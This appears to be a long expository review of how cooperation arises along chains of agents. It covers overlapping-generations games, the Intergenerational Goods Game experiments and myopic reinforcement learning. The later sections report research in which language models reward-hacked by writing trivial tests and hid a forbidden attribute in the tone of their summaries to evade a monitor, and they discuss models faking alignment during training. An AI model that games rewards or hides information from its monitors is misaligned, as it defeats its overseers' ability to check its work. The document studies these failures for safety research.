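Under the copying rule, an agent's rewards don't depend on what its predecessor did, so it has no reason to treat a refuser differently. Under the standing rule, an agent that gives to a refuser loses 1/2 and gets nothing back, while one that withholds loses nothing and receives 1. If agents weight rewards in old age by δ, supporting a predecessor in good standing is worthwhile when δ > c/b, and withholding from one in bad standing is worthwhile at any δ.

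The line also recovers quickly from a refusal. If agent 5 refuses agent 4, agent 6 withholds from agent 5 and keeps its good standing, and agent 7 gives to agent 6. Agents 4, 5, 6 and 7 then get −1/2, 0, 1 and 1/2. The two missing gifts lower the line's total payoff by 1, and giving continues as before.

Agent 6 has to penalize agent 5 for refusing to help agent 4, even though the refusal did not harm agent 6. *The Evolution of Norms* uses the term "social norms" only for rules like this, where people who were not harmed also punish the offender.

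Agents with a complete record could use a harsher rule and stop giving forever after the first refusal. An agent would then have no reason to start giving again, because its successor would withhold from it anyway. But Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argue in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that a later generation in the same situation as the founders must do at least as well as the founders did. The agents who come after a refusal have the same goods and opportunities as the founders, so by this argument they should not expect to get 0, which is a reason to doubt the threat. The standing rule is less open to this objection, because the agent after a refuser gets 1.

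### Longer overlaps

Members of a firm or a committee usually spend more than one round with their successors. Economists model this as a repeated game with overlapping generations. In the version in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024), n players take part in every round. Every T rounds, one player retires and a newcomer takes their place, so each player stays for nT rounds.

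With two players and T = 10, everyone spends ten rounds as a junior and ten as a senior. They play the prisoner's dilemma in every round, again with b = 1 and c = 1/2, and don't discount later rewards. Suppose they agree that both will cooperate in every round except the senior's last, when the senior may defect but the junior must still cooperate. If anyone breaks the agreement, all players defect from then on.

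A player then earns 4 as a junior and 5.5 as a senior. In its second-to-last round, the senior could save 1/2 by defecting, but it would lose the 1 it expects in its last round. In that last round, the junior gives up 1/2 to help the senior and gets nothing back, because helping protects the 5.5 it will earn later. Two players who arrived and left together would defect in all 20 rounds by backward induction and earn 0. When players overlap instead, each one's last round comes while its partner still has ten rounds left.

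*Charity* (Hammond, 1975) was a forerunner of this research, which explains cooperation by rewards and penalties that link one generation to the next. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people with finite careers cooperate more in an organisation with no end date than a static model would predict. It also showed that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best. In the example above, the junior similarly takes an extra loss at first and recovers it as a senior.

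Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for such games. Players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. The example shows why the result is approximate. Players earn 9.5 over 20 rounds, or 0.475 per round, compared with 0.5 for unbroken cooperation. With an overlap of 100 rounds, the average rises to 0.4975.

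Kandori's theorem holds without any special assumption about the stage game. The game does not even need several equilibria, which cooperation usually requires when the last round is known. Other folk theorems for three or more players require payoffs to be varied enough that the group can reward those who punish a defector without also rewarding the defector. With overlapping generations, the group can reward the punishers after the defector has retired.

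The theorem requires agents to be patient over a whole career. As Kim and Morooka explain, Kandori worked with undiscounted payoffs and noted that a discount factor close enough to 1 would also work. How close it must be depends on the length of the overlap. At δ = 0.99, a reward ten rounds away keeps 90% of its value, but one 1,000 rounds away keeps almost none.

Heavy discounting can also increase what the players could earn, because juniors and seniors then value the same round differently. Kim and Morooka proved that the set of average payoffs that players could produce depends on δ and T only through δᵀ, and never shrinks when δᵀ falls. Suppose that seniors always help juniors and juniors never help seniors. Each player then receives b in each of its first ten rounds and loses c in each of its last ten. If δᵀ = 1/4, this is worth an average of 0.7 per round, compared with 0.5 for mutual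 cooperation. But no threat can make seniors help, because juniors give them nothing that could be withheld, as in a one-way chain. A senior who refuses gets 0 in each remaining round instead of losing c. The result therefore shows what players could earn, but not that self-interested players would keep to the arrangement.

### What newcomers know about the past

*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) points out that the folk theorems for overlapping generations also assume that newcomers know everything that happened before they arrived. This assumption can matter a lot, as it does for the standing rule, under which an agent that gives has the same standing as its predecessor and an agent that withholds has the opposite standing. Standing is therefore good when the number of refusals since the start of the line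 is even, and bad when it is odd. An agent that sees only the last 20 actions can't work out its predecessor's standing unless someone tells it what the standing was 20 steps ago.

No other rule avoids the difficulty if agents see only a limited past and always have a strict preference between their options. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on information rule out transfers in the consumption-loan model unless agents randomise. Suppose that each agent sees the last three actions. Agent 8 is then the last to see what agent 5 did. Its reward depends on agent 9, which doesn't see agent 5's action, so agent 8 has no reason to let that action affect its choice. Agent 7's reward depends on agent 8, so agent 7 has no reason to either, and the same is then true of agent 6. Agent 5 therefore keeps what it has, because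 agent 6 won't reward it for giving. The same argument works for any longer finite window.

Q-learners that observe only their predecessor's action would probably run into the same problem. A learner's reward depends on its own action and its successor's response, so its value estimate for each action would tend towards the same number whether its predecessor gave or refused. It would then have no lasting reason to punish a refusal, so its predecessor would have no lasting reason to give.

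Randomising can sustain cooperation, but the arrangement is fragile. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, suppose that agents always give if their predecessor gave, and give half the time if it refused. An agent that gives loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. An agent that refuses loses nothing and receives 1/2 on average. Since both choices have the same expected payoff, the agent is willing to follow this strategy whether its predecessor gave or refused.

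If the cost of giving varies slightly and each agent knows only its own cost, an agent will give when its cost is slightly low and withhold when it is slightly high, regardless of what its predecessor did. Giving therefore earns nothing in return. Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, showed that small random changes to agents' preferences make such equilibria break down until nobody gives. This is a serious weakness because real agents always differ a little in their rewards.

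Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris extended the argument to a broad class of games in which one player moves at a time and at most one player lives forever. The argument doesn't apply when several players move at once. Two players can then each respond to a past event because they expect the other to do the same, so a short memory can be enough for cooperation.

Bhaskar also suggested that money can make up for a short memory. An old person can offer money to the young in return for support, and the young accept it because they expect to use it the same way later. Nobody has to know how earlier generations behaved.

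A summary of the past can sometimes sustain cooperation better than a detailed record. In an example by Bhaskar and colleagues, giving lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its predecessor's by 2. Each agent sees only how many of the last two agents gave, and gives only if the number is 2. If the number is 0, the next agent will see at most 1 and withhold, so the current agent gains nothing by giving. If the number is 1, the agent can't tell which of the two refused. Giving benefits the agent if the earlier one refused, because the next agent will then see a 2 and give. If the more recent one refused, the next agent will see a 1 and withhold. The agent therefore withholds as long as it thinks the more recent agent is the likelier refuser. This belief is natural because a single refusal in a line of givers first appears as the more recent of the two actions. If agents saw the two actions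 separately, they would know when giving benefits them, and the threat to withhold would no longer be credible.

Predecessors could also tell newcomers what happened. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, studied such messages as a substitute for memory. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that messages would preserve a full history. An owner selling a firm, for example, has an incentive to report whichever past makes the firm look most valuable. In the giving game, an agent in bad standing would likewise prefer its successor to believe it had been in good standing. A standing rule therefore works best if someone with no stake in the outcome keeps the record.

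### Records that players can edit

Records can also support cooperation among strangers. In what economists call community enforcement, players change partners after every round, and how others treat them depends on how they treated earlier partners. Small communities can sustain cooperation without records, because victims of a defection defect in turn, and the reaction eventually reaches the player who started it. In a one-way chain, the reaction never returns to the defector. Larger communities need some information about each player's past, but not much. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) found strategies that sustain cooperation when players see only a few of a partner's past actions, even if a small share of the population behaves in a fixed way.

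In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studied players who can delete entries from their own records, as when a restaurant pays a customer to remove a bad review. A player's new partner sees the remaining entries but not how many times that player has played. Pei proved that players who live long enough will almost always defect.

The proof relies on the fact that a player can always keep its present record by deleting the latest entry. Its prospects therefore never get worse, and it will cooperate only if doing so improves them enough to make up for the payoff it gives up. Because prospects can improve only so far, a player will cooperate only a limited number of times in its life. If 20 cooperative acts are enough to give a player the best possible prospects, they make up 20% of a life of 100 rounds but only 0.2% of a life of 10,000. In most repeated games, by contrast,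 a longer expected life makes cooperation easier.

Players with very short lives won't cooperate either, because they have too little future to gain from it. But Pei found equilibria with some cooperation at intermediate lifespans. In these, players who have cooperated at least once become seniors and defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Becoming a senior is worth the lost payoff as long as there are enough juniors to benefit from. If players live too long, seniors outnumber juniors and the advantage disappears.

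These equilibria can survive small private differences in payoffs only if cooperating lowers an agent's payoff less against a defector than against a cooperator. In the cost-and-benefit model, it lowers the payoff by c in both cases. Pei also proves that no cooperation robust to these differences is then possible at any lifespan.

### The Intergenerational Goods Game

People have played a version of the one-way chain for money. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, called generations. The first generation received a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled to 100 for the next one. Otherwise it stayed empty, and all later generations earned nothing from it. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

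A group that takes 50 units instead of 100 gives up 50. If each later group also takes 50, they can expect to take 200 units in total, since on average four more generations will follow. The ratio of cost to benefit is therefore 1/4. The group that made the sacrifice gets none of the benefit, so a player who cares only about money should take 20.

Hauser and colleagues compared three ways of deciding how much to take from a pool, with 20 pools for each. In the first, members chose individually. In the second, each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. In the third, a partial vote, the median rule bound only three members, and the other two chose for themselves. The table shows the percentage of groups that left a full pool. The figures for all generations count groups that inherited an empty pool as failures.

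| How the group decided | First generation | All generations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 20 | 6 |
| Partial vote | 70 | 32 |
| Binding vote | 100 | 100 |

When members chose individually, no pool was still full when the fourth generation arrived. Yet 68% of the participants took no more than 10 units, a fair share of the sustainable amount. A minority emptied the pools, because one member who takes 20 can push the total over 50 even if the others show restraint.

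The vote worked partly because it needs fewer cooperators. If each person has an independent 68% chance of cooperating, all five members of a group will cooperate about 15% of the time, but at least three will do so about 81% of the time. The vote also raised the share of people who proposed 10 or fewer to 88%, and at that rate a group has a majority of cooperators about 99% of the time. Hauser and colleagues attribute this rise to conditional cooperators, people who will make a sacrifice if others do too. Under a binding vote, they know that nobody in their group will take more than they do. They have no such assurance under the partial vote, because even if the three voters take 10 units each, the pool is lost if the other two take more than 20 between them.

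The binding vote still worked fairly well when the researchers required a larger sacrifice or shortened the future. The ratios in this table come from the same calculation as above.

| Most the group could take | Chance of another generation | Cost-to-benefit ratio | Pools sustained, all generations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 50 | 70% | 0.43 | 94 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.67 | 89 |
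| 40 | 80% | 0.38 | 81 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.58 | 71 |

Survival doesn't follow the ratio closely. People seem to have responded more to the size of their own sacrifice than to how many later groups would benefit. The comparison is rough, though, because the series with a lower chance of continuing were mostly shorter, so an empty pool affected fewer later generations.

These results are consistent with the dominance proof, which applies to agents that value only their own reward. A selfish player would vote for full cooperation in an ordinary public goods game, where a group's restraint benefits its own members, but would vote to take 20 in this game. Hauser and colleagues note that a group of such players would empty the pool with or without voting. The pools survived because most participants were willing to give up some money for strangers who would come later. The maximum bonus was only one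 dollar, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up when more is at stake.

In *Inter-Generational Thoughtfulness in a Dynamic Public Good Experiment*, Spiller and Bolle had groups of four choose over 15 periods between a clean investment and a more profitable one that added to a stock of pollution. Groups cooperated more when another group would inherit their pollution in a later session, even though the heirs could not repay them. Simple altruism explained this behaviour better than the other social preferences Spiller and Bolle considered.

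People rarely know exactly how much they can take before a resource collapses. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. They repeated the game with a limit of 40 units and a 70% chance of another generation, telling some groups the limit and others only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, 17% of the groups that knew the limit left a full pool, compared with 23% of those that didn't. With a binding vote, the figures were 88% and 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study had only ten pools per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

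To separate the two effects of voting, Balmford and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups from the recorded decisions. They also applied the median rule to people who had chosen without a vote, to see how much the rule would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour. The percentages of simulated groups that left a full pool were as follows:

| Decisions used | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
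| Individual choices, added up | 19 | 8 |
| Individual choices, with the median rule applied | 33 | 56 |
| Proposals made under the vote | 90 | 78 |

When people knew the limit, most of the improvement came from changed behaviour; otherwise, most of it came from the median rule, which cancels out extreme choices. Participants' decisions also tracked what they thought the rest of their group would do, as one would expect of conditional cooperators.

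A vote could help reinforcement learners only if they had a similar concern for later groups. If each learner's reward were only the number of units it received, all five would learn to propose 20, and the median rule would select 20.

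## How the episode boundary decides what a learner takes into account

The people who preserved the pools gave up money for strangers. A single learner that acts at every position in the sequence does not need to care about others to help, because it receives the benefit itself one step later. Whether it learns to help depends on whether its training includes the reward from that later step.

### One learner in every place

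As before, aₜ is 1 if the learner cooperates at step t and 0 if it defects, and each cooperative act is worth γb − c to a learner that also acts next. Its discounted return from step 0 is

b·a₋₁ + (γb − c)(a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …)

The first term is the inheritance from the previous step. The learner therefore does best to cooperate at every step if γ > c/b, even without memory or a threat of punishment, and at no step if γ < c/b.

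Designers often use no discounting and instead add up the rewards over an episode of fixed length. Suppose an episode has L steps and the policy can't tell how many have passed, so it cooperates with the same probability p at each. The first L − 1 cooperative acts each add b − c to the episode's total. The last one costs c, and its benefit arrives after the episode has ended. Apart from the inheritance, the expected total is

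p[(L − 1)b − Lc]

This rises with p when (L − 1)/L > c/b. Here (L − 1)/L is the share of steps whose benefit arrives within the episode, and it has the same role as γ. If an episode instead ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, its average length is L = 1/(1 − γ), and (L − 1)/L equals γ.

A learner that can observe the current step can choose a separate probability of cooperating for each step. Cooperating is then worth b − c at every step except the last, where it is worth −c, so the learner cooperates until the final step and then defects. The table shows the result for b = 1 and c = 1/2, with the best total (excluding the inheritance) in brackets.

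| Steps in the episode | Clock hidden | Clock visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (0) | Defects (0) |
| 2 | Indifferent (0) | Cooperates once, then defects (1/2) |
| 3 | Cooperates (1/2) | Cooperates twice, then defects (1) |
| 10 | Cooperates (4) | Cooperates nine times, then defects (4.5) |

Between two self-interested players, a known last round undermines cooperation in all the earlier rounds, but here it affects only the last step. Helping at step 9 increases the learner's reward at step 10 whether or not it defects at step 10, so defecting at the end doesn't remove its reason to help earlier.

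A learner that cannot tell which step it is on treats all steps alike, which can increase or reduce cooperation. With b = 1 and c = 0.9, such a learner defects throughout any episode shorter than ten steps, while one that knows the current step cooperates until the last one. Leaving the step number out of the observations may not hide it, since a learner with memory can count its own actions.

### What carries over when an episode ends

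The usual assumption that episodes are independent, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, also makes, can fail because several things may pass from one episode to another:

- **The state of the environment.** Users whom a recommender drove away yesterday are still absent today.
- **The learner's weights.** These are the numbers that training adjusts. What the learner does in one episode determines the data it learns from, and so the policy it uses in the next.
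- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings such as the learning rate, which a tuning process may change between episodes according to how well the learner did.
- **Memory.** Notes, a stored transcript or a network's internal state can give a later episode information from an earlier one.

Training teaches a learner to help its later self only if the effects of its earlier actions carry over and training credits those actions with the later reward. A designer can prevent this by resetting everything that affects later rewards, or by ensuring that no update to the earlier behaviour depends on those rewards. Many systems in use can't reset their surroundings, so their designers can only use the second method.

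Time limits can weaken that safeguard. According to the thesis, a trajectory stopped by a time limit is only a segment of a full episode, because the agent never reached a terminal state. Designers of value-based learners often allow for this by adding the estimated value of the state where the segment stopped. In the line of agents, that estimate is b higher if the last action was cooperative. Cooperating at the cut-off is then worth γb − c, as at any other step, so the boundary no longer has an effect.

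### The named episode and the optimised one

A designer may call some unit an episode while training optimises over a longer stretch. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes the two. The "intuitive episode" is the natural-seeming unit the designer has chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, that period may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update could have depended on anything later. A model can still acquire goals that extend beyond this period, a possibility that matters most for advanced language models.

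In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The gift is ten times what the agent gives up, so training that adds up reward over even two days would favour giving. If training counts each day's reward separately, a policy-gradient method should learn to take the 1 unit.

Carlsmith was unsure about one step of that argument. An agent that inherits a benefit gets more reward than it expected, and policy gradients strengthen actions in proportion to reward, so they might strengthen the policy that produced the inheritance.

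A short calculation shows that on average they don't. Take REINFORCE with γ = 0, b = 1, c = 1/2 and p = 1/2. Each update shifts the policy towards cooperating in proportion to the reward times 1 − p if the learner has just cooperated, or times −p if it has just defected. If the previous step was cooperation, the rewards are 1/2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the shifts are +1/4 and −1/2, which average −1/8. If the previous step was defection, the rewards are −1/2 and 0, so the shifts are −1/4 and 0, which also average −1/8. The inherited benefit strengthens whichever action follows it. Since either action may follow, these effects cancel on average and only the cost c remains.

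Other training methods do connect units that a designer treats as separate episodes. When developers train a language model to predict text, errors on later words also adjust the computations that the model performed at earlier ones. Carlsmith notes that anyone who called each word an episode would wrongly conclude that training never rewards preparing for later words. Designers can also accidentally extend the period that training optimises over. If they sometimes go back and edit the reward for a finished episode, a model that cares about that reward has a reason to protect the record after the episode ends.

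Developers of language-model agents now use the word "episode" for very different portions of a task. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) divides a long task into episodes that each start from a short summary of progress, and gives all of them the reward earned in the last. An early episode in which the agent works on a useful summary therefore gets credit when later episodes succeed. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an episode contains many trajectories, including those of helper agents, but has only one final reward. Both papers optimise over the whole task, but an episode is only part of the task in the first paper and all of it in the second.

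Some developers deliberately make learners count rewards from beyond the episode boundary. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sets of three attempts at the same task. The environment reset before each new attempt, but the agents kept their transcripts and written reflections. The return for an action included the rewards from later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. In the model with b = 1 and c = 1/2, that factor is just high enough to make helping the next attempt worthwhile. After three attempts, the agents' success rates on two puzzles and a simulated shopping task were 11, 14 and 19 percentage points above those of agents trained on independent attempts. *MAGE* (2026) also uses separate discount factors within and between episodes, but rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before.

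An agent can learn behaviour that helps it in later episodes even when its training gives no weight to the rewards from those episodes. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose actions in tasks that stayed the same for about 30 episodes on average. The model could use what it had seen in earlier episodes, so exploring early could help it later. In a game with three slot machines, it still explored when the discount factor between episodes was 0, meaning that rewards from later episodes did not count, and it lost no appreciable reward. In a grid maze, setting the discount factor to 0 lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

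Rentschler and Roberts attribute the remaining exploration to an effect like Thompson sampling, a method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. The model's choices were almost random when it had little experience and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. The early variation helped in later episodes, even though training gave it no credit for that benefit.

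### Why some researchers want myopic learners

The main reason to make an agent myopic is to prevent deception, as in the button example. *Open Problems with Myopia* also considers an agent that earns reward by imitating a person. A far-sighted imitator might give the person a very simple plan, because someone following a simple plan is easier to imitate. A myopic imitator would gain nothing from this. However, *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition.

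The drawback is that useful work often requires foresight. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use an overseer to supply it. They train the agent on each step alone, with γ = 0, but the reward for each step includes the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the line of agents, the learner would help if the overseer's approval of helping was worth more than c. The real benefit b would affect the learner only through the overseer's prediction of it.

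Myopic training is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The myopically trained model had a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

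In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made the applicant's nationality perfectly predict the correct decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary learner hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, while the myopic learner did not. Hiding it was a form of cooperation between the two steps, which the designers wanted to prevent.

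The method works only if approval does not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. This made real outcomes part of the reward again. The learner soon found ways to pass nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

Myopic training also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The language-model experiments ran for only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for later systems whose plans people might be unable to judge, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

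### A test with a past self

A designer who sets γ to 0 would expect the learner to ignore the next step. In the test that Krueger and colleagues built to check this, the learner can't see its own previous action. Its rewards are those of the standard example, each lowered by 1/2:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

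Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though it did not exist. The incentive to cooperate is present here, since steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −1/2. A learner passes if it mostly defects, meaning that the incentive stays hidden.

A second test uses prediction instead of rewards. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if its prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other number has no variance at the next step. Moving that prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 increases the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and reduces it by the other number's variance one step later. In the model, c is about 0.25 and b is that variance.

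Plain learning algorithms passed both tests with almost no exceptions. REINFORCE with γ = 0 learned to defect, as the calculation above predicts. But the same learners often failed once a second process began choosing among them.

### Selection by an outer loop

That process was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment. An inner loop trains each learner as usual for T steps. An outer loop then ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes the learning rates. Engineers use it to find good settings during training, but because it also copies the weights, it can spread a policy as well as a learning rate.

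The inner loop discourages cooperation, while the outer loop favours it whenever b is greater than c. The inner loop counts only the present cost of cooperating, so cooperating with probability p lowers a learner's expected reward by cp. The outer loop compares learners by the reward they receive, including the effects of their own earlier actions. A learner that has kept the same p for more than one step therefore receives (b − c)p on average, apart from the constant.

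Krueger and colleagues tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common when the intervals between rounds of copying were shorter, because the inner loop had less time to undo the selection.

Selection produced cooperation even at T = 1, when the outer loop evaluated learners on a single step. To explain this, Krueger and colleagues imagined five learners that always cooperate until one of them, A1, switches to defection. After each step, the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. The first two steps below come from their description, and the rest follow from the same rule if ties are broken as shown.

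| Step | A1 | A2 | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | A2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A1 remains a defector |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A1 remains a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | A2 becomes a cooperator |

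A defector does well only on its first step in a place that a cooperator has left in good condition. After that, its own earlier defection lowers its reward, and the outer loop replaces it. Because learners usually act now as they did before, ranking them by present reward also rewards past cooperation. An agent could reason similarly from its likeness to its predecessor, but the learners here do no reasoning.

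Krueger and colleagues ran a control to separate this effect from that of the outer loop's longer time horizon. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last T steps. The learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. This fits the condition for episodes of L steps, under which one step favours defection, two steps favour neither choice, and more than two favour cooperation.

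Carlsmith observes that many forms of development contain a weak outer loop, since researchers try several training methods and keep those that work best. Carlsmith expects this loop to have little influence because it selects from far fewer candidates than an inner loop does. Population-based training has a strong outer loop because it copies weights directly, many times in one run.

### How a myopic Q-learner came to cooperate

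Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of the five runs in their main figure, the learner cooperated on 80% to 90% of steps. Ten of the 30 total runs ended in mostly cooperative play, and cooperation still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

The learner could not see its previous action, so it kept only two numbers: the average reward it had received for cooperating and the average for defecting. It usually took the action with the higher average, which is called the greedy action, and on 10% of steps it chose at random. A random choice picks the greedy action half the time, so the learner took it on 95% of steps overall. While the greedy action stays the same, the expected rewards are:

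| Greedy action | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows. But the learner's averages combine experience from both, and the mixture can hide this advantage.

Suppose cooperating is the greedy action. The learner defects on only about 5% of steps, usually after cooperating, and then receives 1/2. These occasional rewards raise the average for defecting until it passes the average for cooperating, and the greedy action changes. The first defection earns another 1/2, but the next follows a defection and earns −1/2, as do most of those after it. The learner now defects on 95% of steps, so the average for defecting falls quickly. Because the learner rarely cooperates, the average for cooperating hardly moves and still reflects the higher rewards of the earlier period. Defecting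 soon has the lower average, and the learner goes back to cooperating.

The learner therefore spends long periods cooperating and short ones defecting, while the two averages stay close together. In the cooperative runs, both were about −0.07. If both equal −0.07, the learner's overall average reward does too. In this game, that reward is −(1 − p)/2, where p is the share of steps on which the learner cooperates, so p is 86%, which agrees with the observed range.

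The threshold c/b appears here too. The two averages are equal when

P(cooperated before | cooperates now) − P(cooperated before | defects now) = c/b

If the greedy action never changed, successive actions would be independent and the left-hand side would be 0. Changes in the greedy action make actions at neighbouring steps resemble each other. Ignoring the steps where the greedy action changes, the left-hand side can reach at most (1 − ε)², where ε is the exploration rate. At ε = 0.1 this maximum is 0.81, well above the required 0.5.

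The same calculation explains why some runs ended in defection. The difference exceeds 0.5 when cooperating has been the greedy action between about 6% and 94% of the time. Within that range, cooperating has the higher average, so its share grows towards the upper limit. Below 6%, defecting has the higher average and the learner stays with it. The learner always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave it a favourable start, with one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and a starting state in which the previous action was cooperative. The result therefore shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but gives little idea of how often non-myopic behaviour arises in practice.

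Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found the same mechanism in two separate Q-learners without memory. Each learner starts with two dollars and can pay them into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is then divided equally. Paying in costs a player c = 2 − g and gives the other player b = g. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that learners with the same initial estimates can sustain cooperation only if ε is below a limit. In terms of c and b, the condition is (1 − ε)² > c/b, which Geng and colleagues also obtained for the one-shot donation game. The mechanism works in each case because the learner's reward depends on an action, taken by a partner or by its past self, that tends to match its own.

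*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also finds that cooperation is more likely with less exploration and smaller updates. It notes that economists usually regard such cooperation as harmful because the learners might be sellers keeping prices high.

Banchio and Mantegazza showed that the effect disappears if the learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. To do this, the learner must know what reward the untried action would have given. In the game against a past self, it would then see at every step that defecting gives 1/2 more. Letting the learner see its previous action would also help, because it could then keep separate averages for the two rows.

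### Context swapping

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment in a fixed order after every step. If there are more learners than steps in the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop next acts.

Under context swapping, the benefit of helping goes to a different learner. The outer loop ranks the two learners against each other, so helping lowers the helper's rank both by reducing its own reward and by raising its rival's. Swapping also stops a Q-learner from associating its present action with the state it finds, because another learner produced that state. None of the Q-learners cooperated on more than half of its steps.

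The technique brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE in most runs with population-based training. The exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. This may be because copying soon fills a small population with near-identical learners. The benefit of helping then often goes to a copy of the helper, and the outer loop may spread that copy instead of the helper.

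Context swapping did not work in a simulation of news recommendation. The simulation had ten types of user, whose interests in ten types of article changed over time. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. Adding population-based training, with 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, made its predictions improve faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. When compared at the same level of accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only above 60% accuracy and reduced them below that.

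Swapping had no clear effect on these changes when combined with population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when used alone. Krueger and colleagues think that the copies had become too different. Each copy of the simulation had developed its own audience, so a recommender suited to one was poorly suited to the next, whereas in the simple tests every copy presents the same problem and a learner can move between them without doing worse. Swapping would also be difficult in a real service, which normally has one body of users and no spare copies.

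No direct replication of these tests seems to have appeared by late 2026, but a larger body of research on "performative prediction" examines models that change their own data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes the field's central distinction, between performatively stable and performatively optimal models. A model is stable if retraining it on data it has influenced leaves it unchanged, and optimal if it has the lowest error once its influence on the data is included. In the game against a past self, defection is stable because it is the best response to any past. Cooperation is optimal because a learner that always cooperates earns 1/2 more per step. Repeated retraining leads towards the stable policy, while selecting models by their performance after deployment can lead towards the optimal one. For a recommender scored on its predictions, such selection may produce an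 audience that is easier to predict.

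## Agents whose choices match their predecessors'

An outer loop can make short-sighted learners cooperate because a learner that helps now usually also helped one step earlier. An agent that can reason about its situation could use the same pattern. If it resembles its predecessor, it might treat its own decision to help as evidence that its predecessor helped too.

### The argument against pressing the button

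*Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument about the button that gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Refraining counts as cooperation, with c = 1 and b = 10. An agent's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

| | Agent refrains | Agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refrained | 0 | 1 |
| Predecessor pressed | −10 | −9 |

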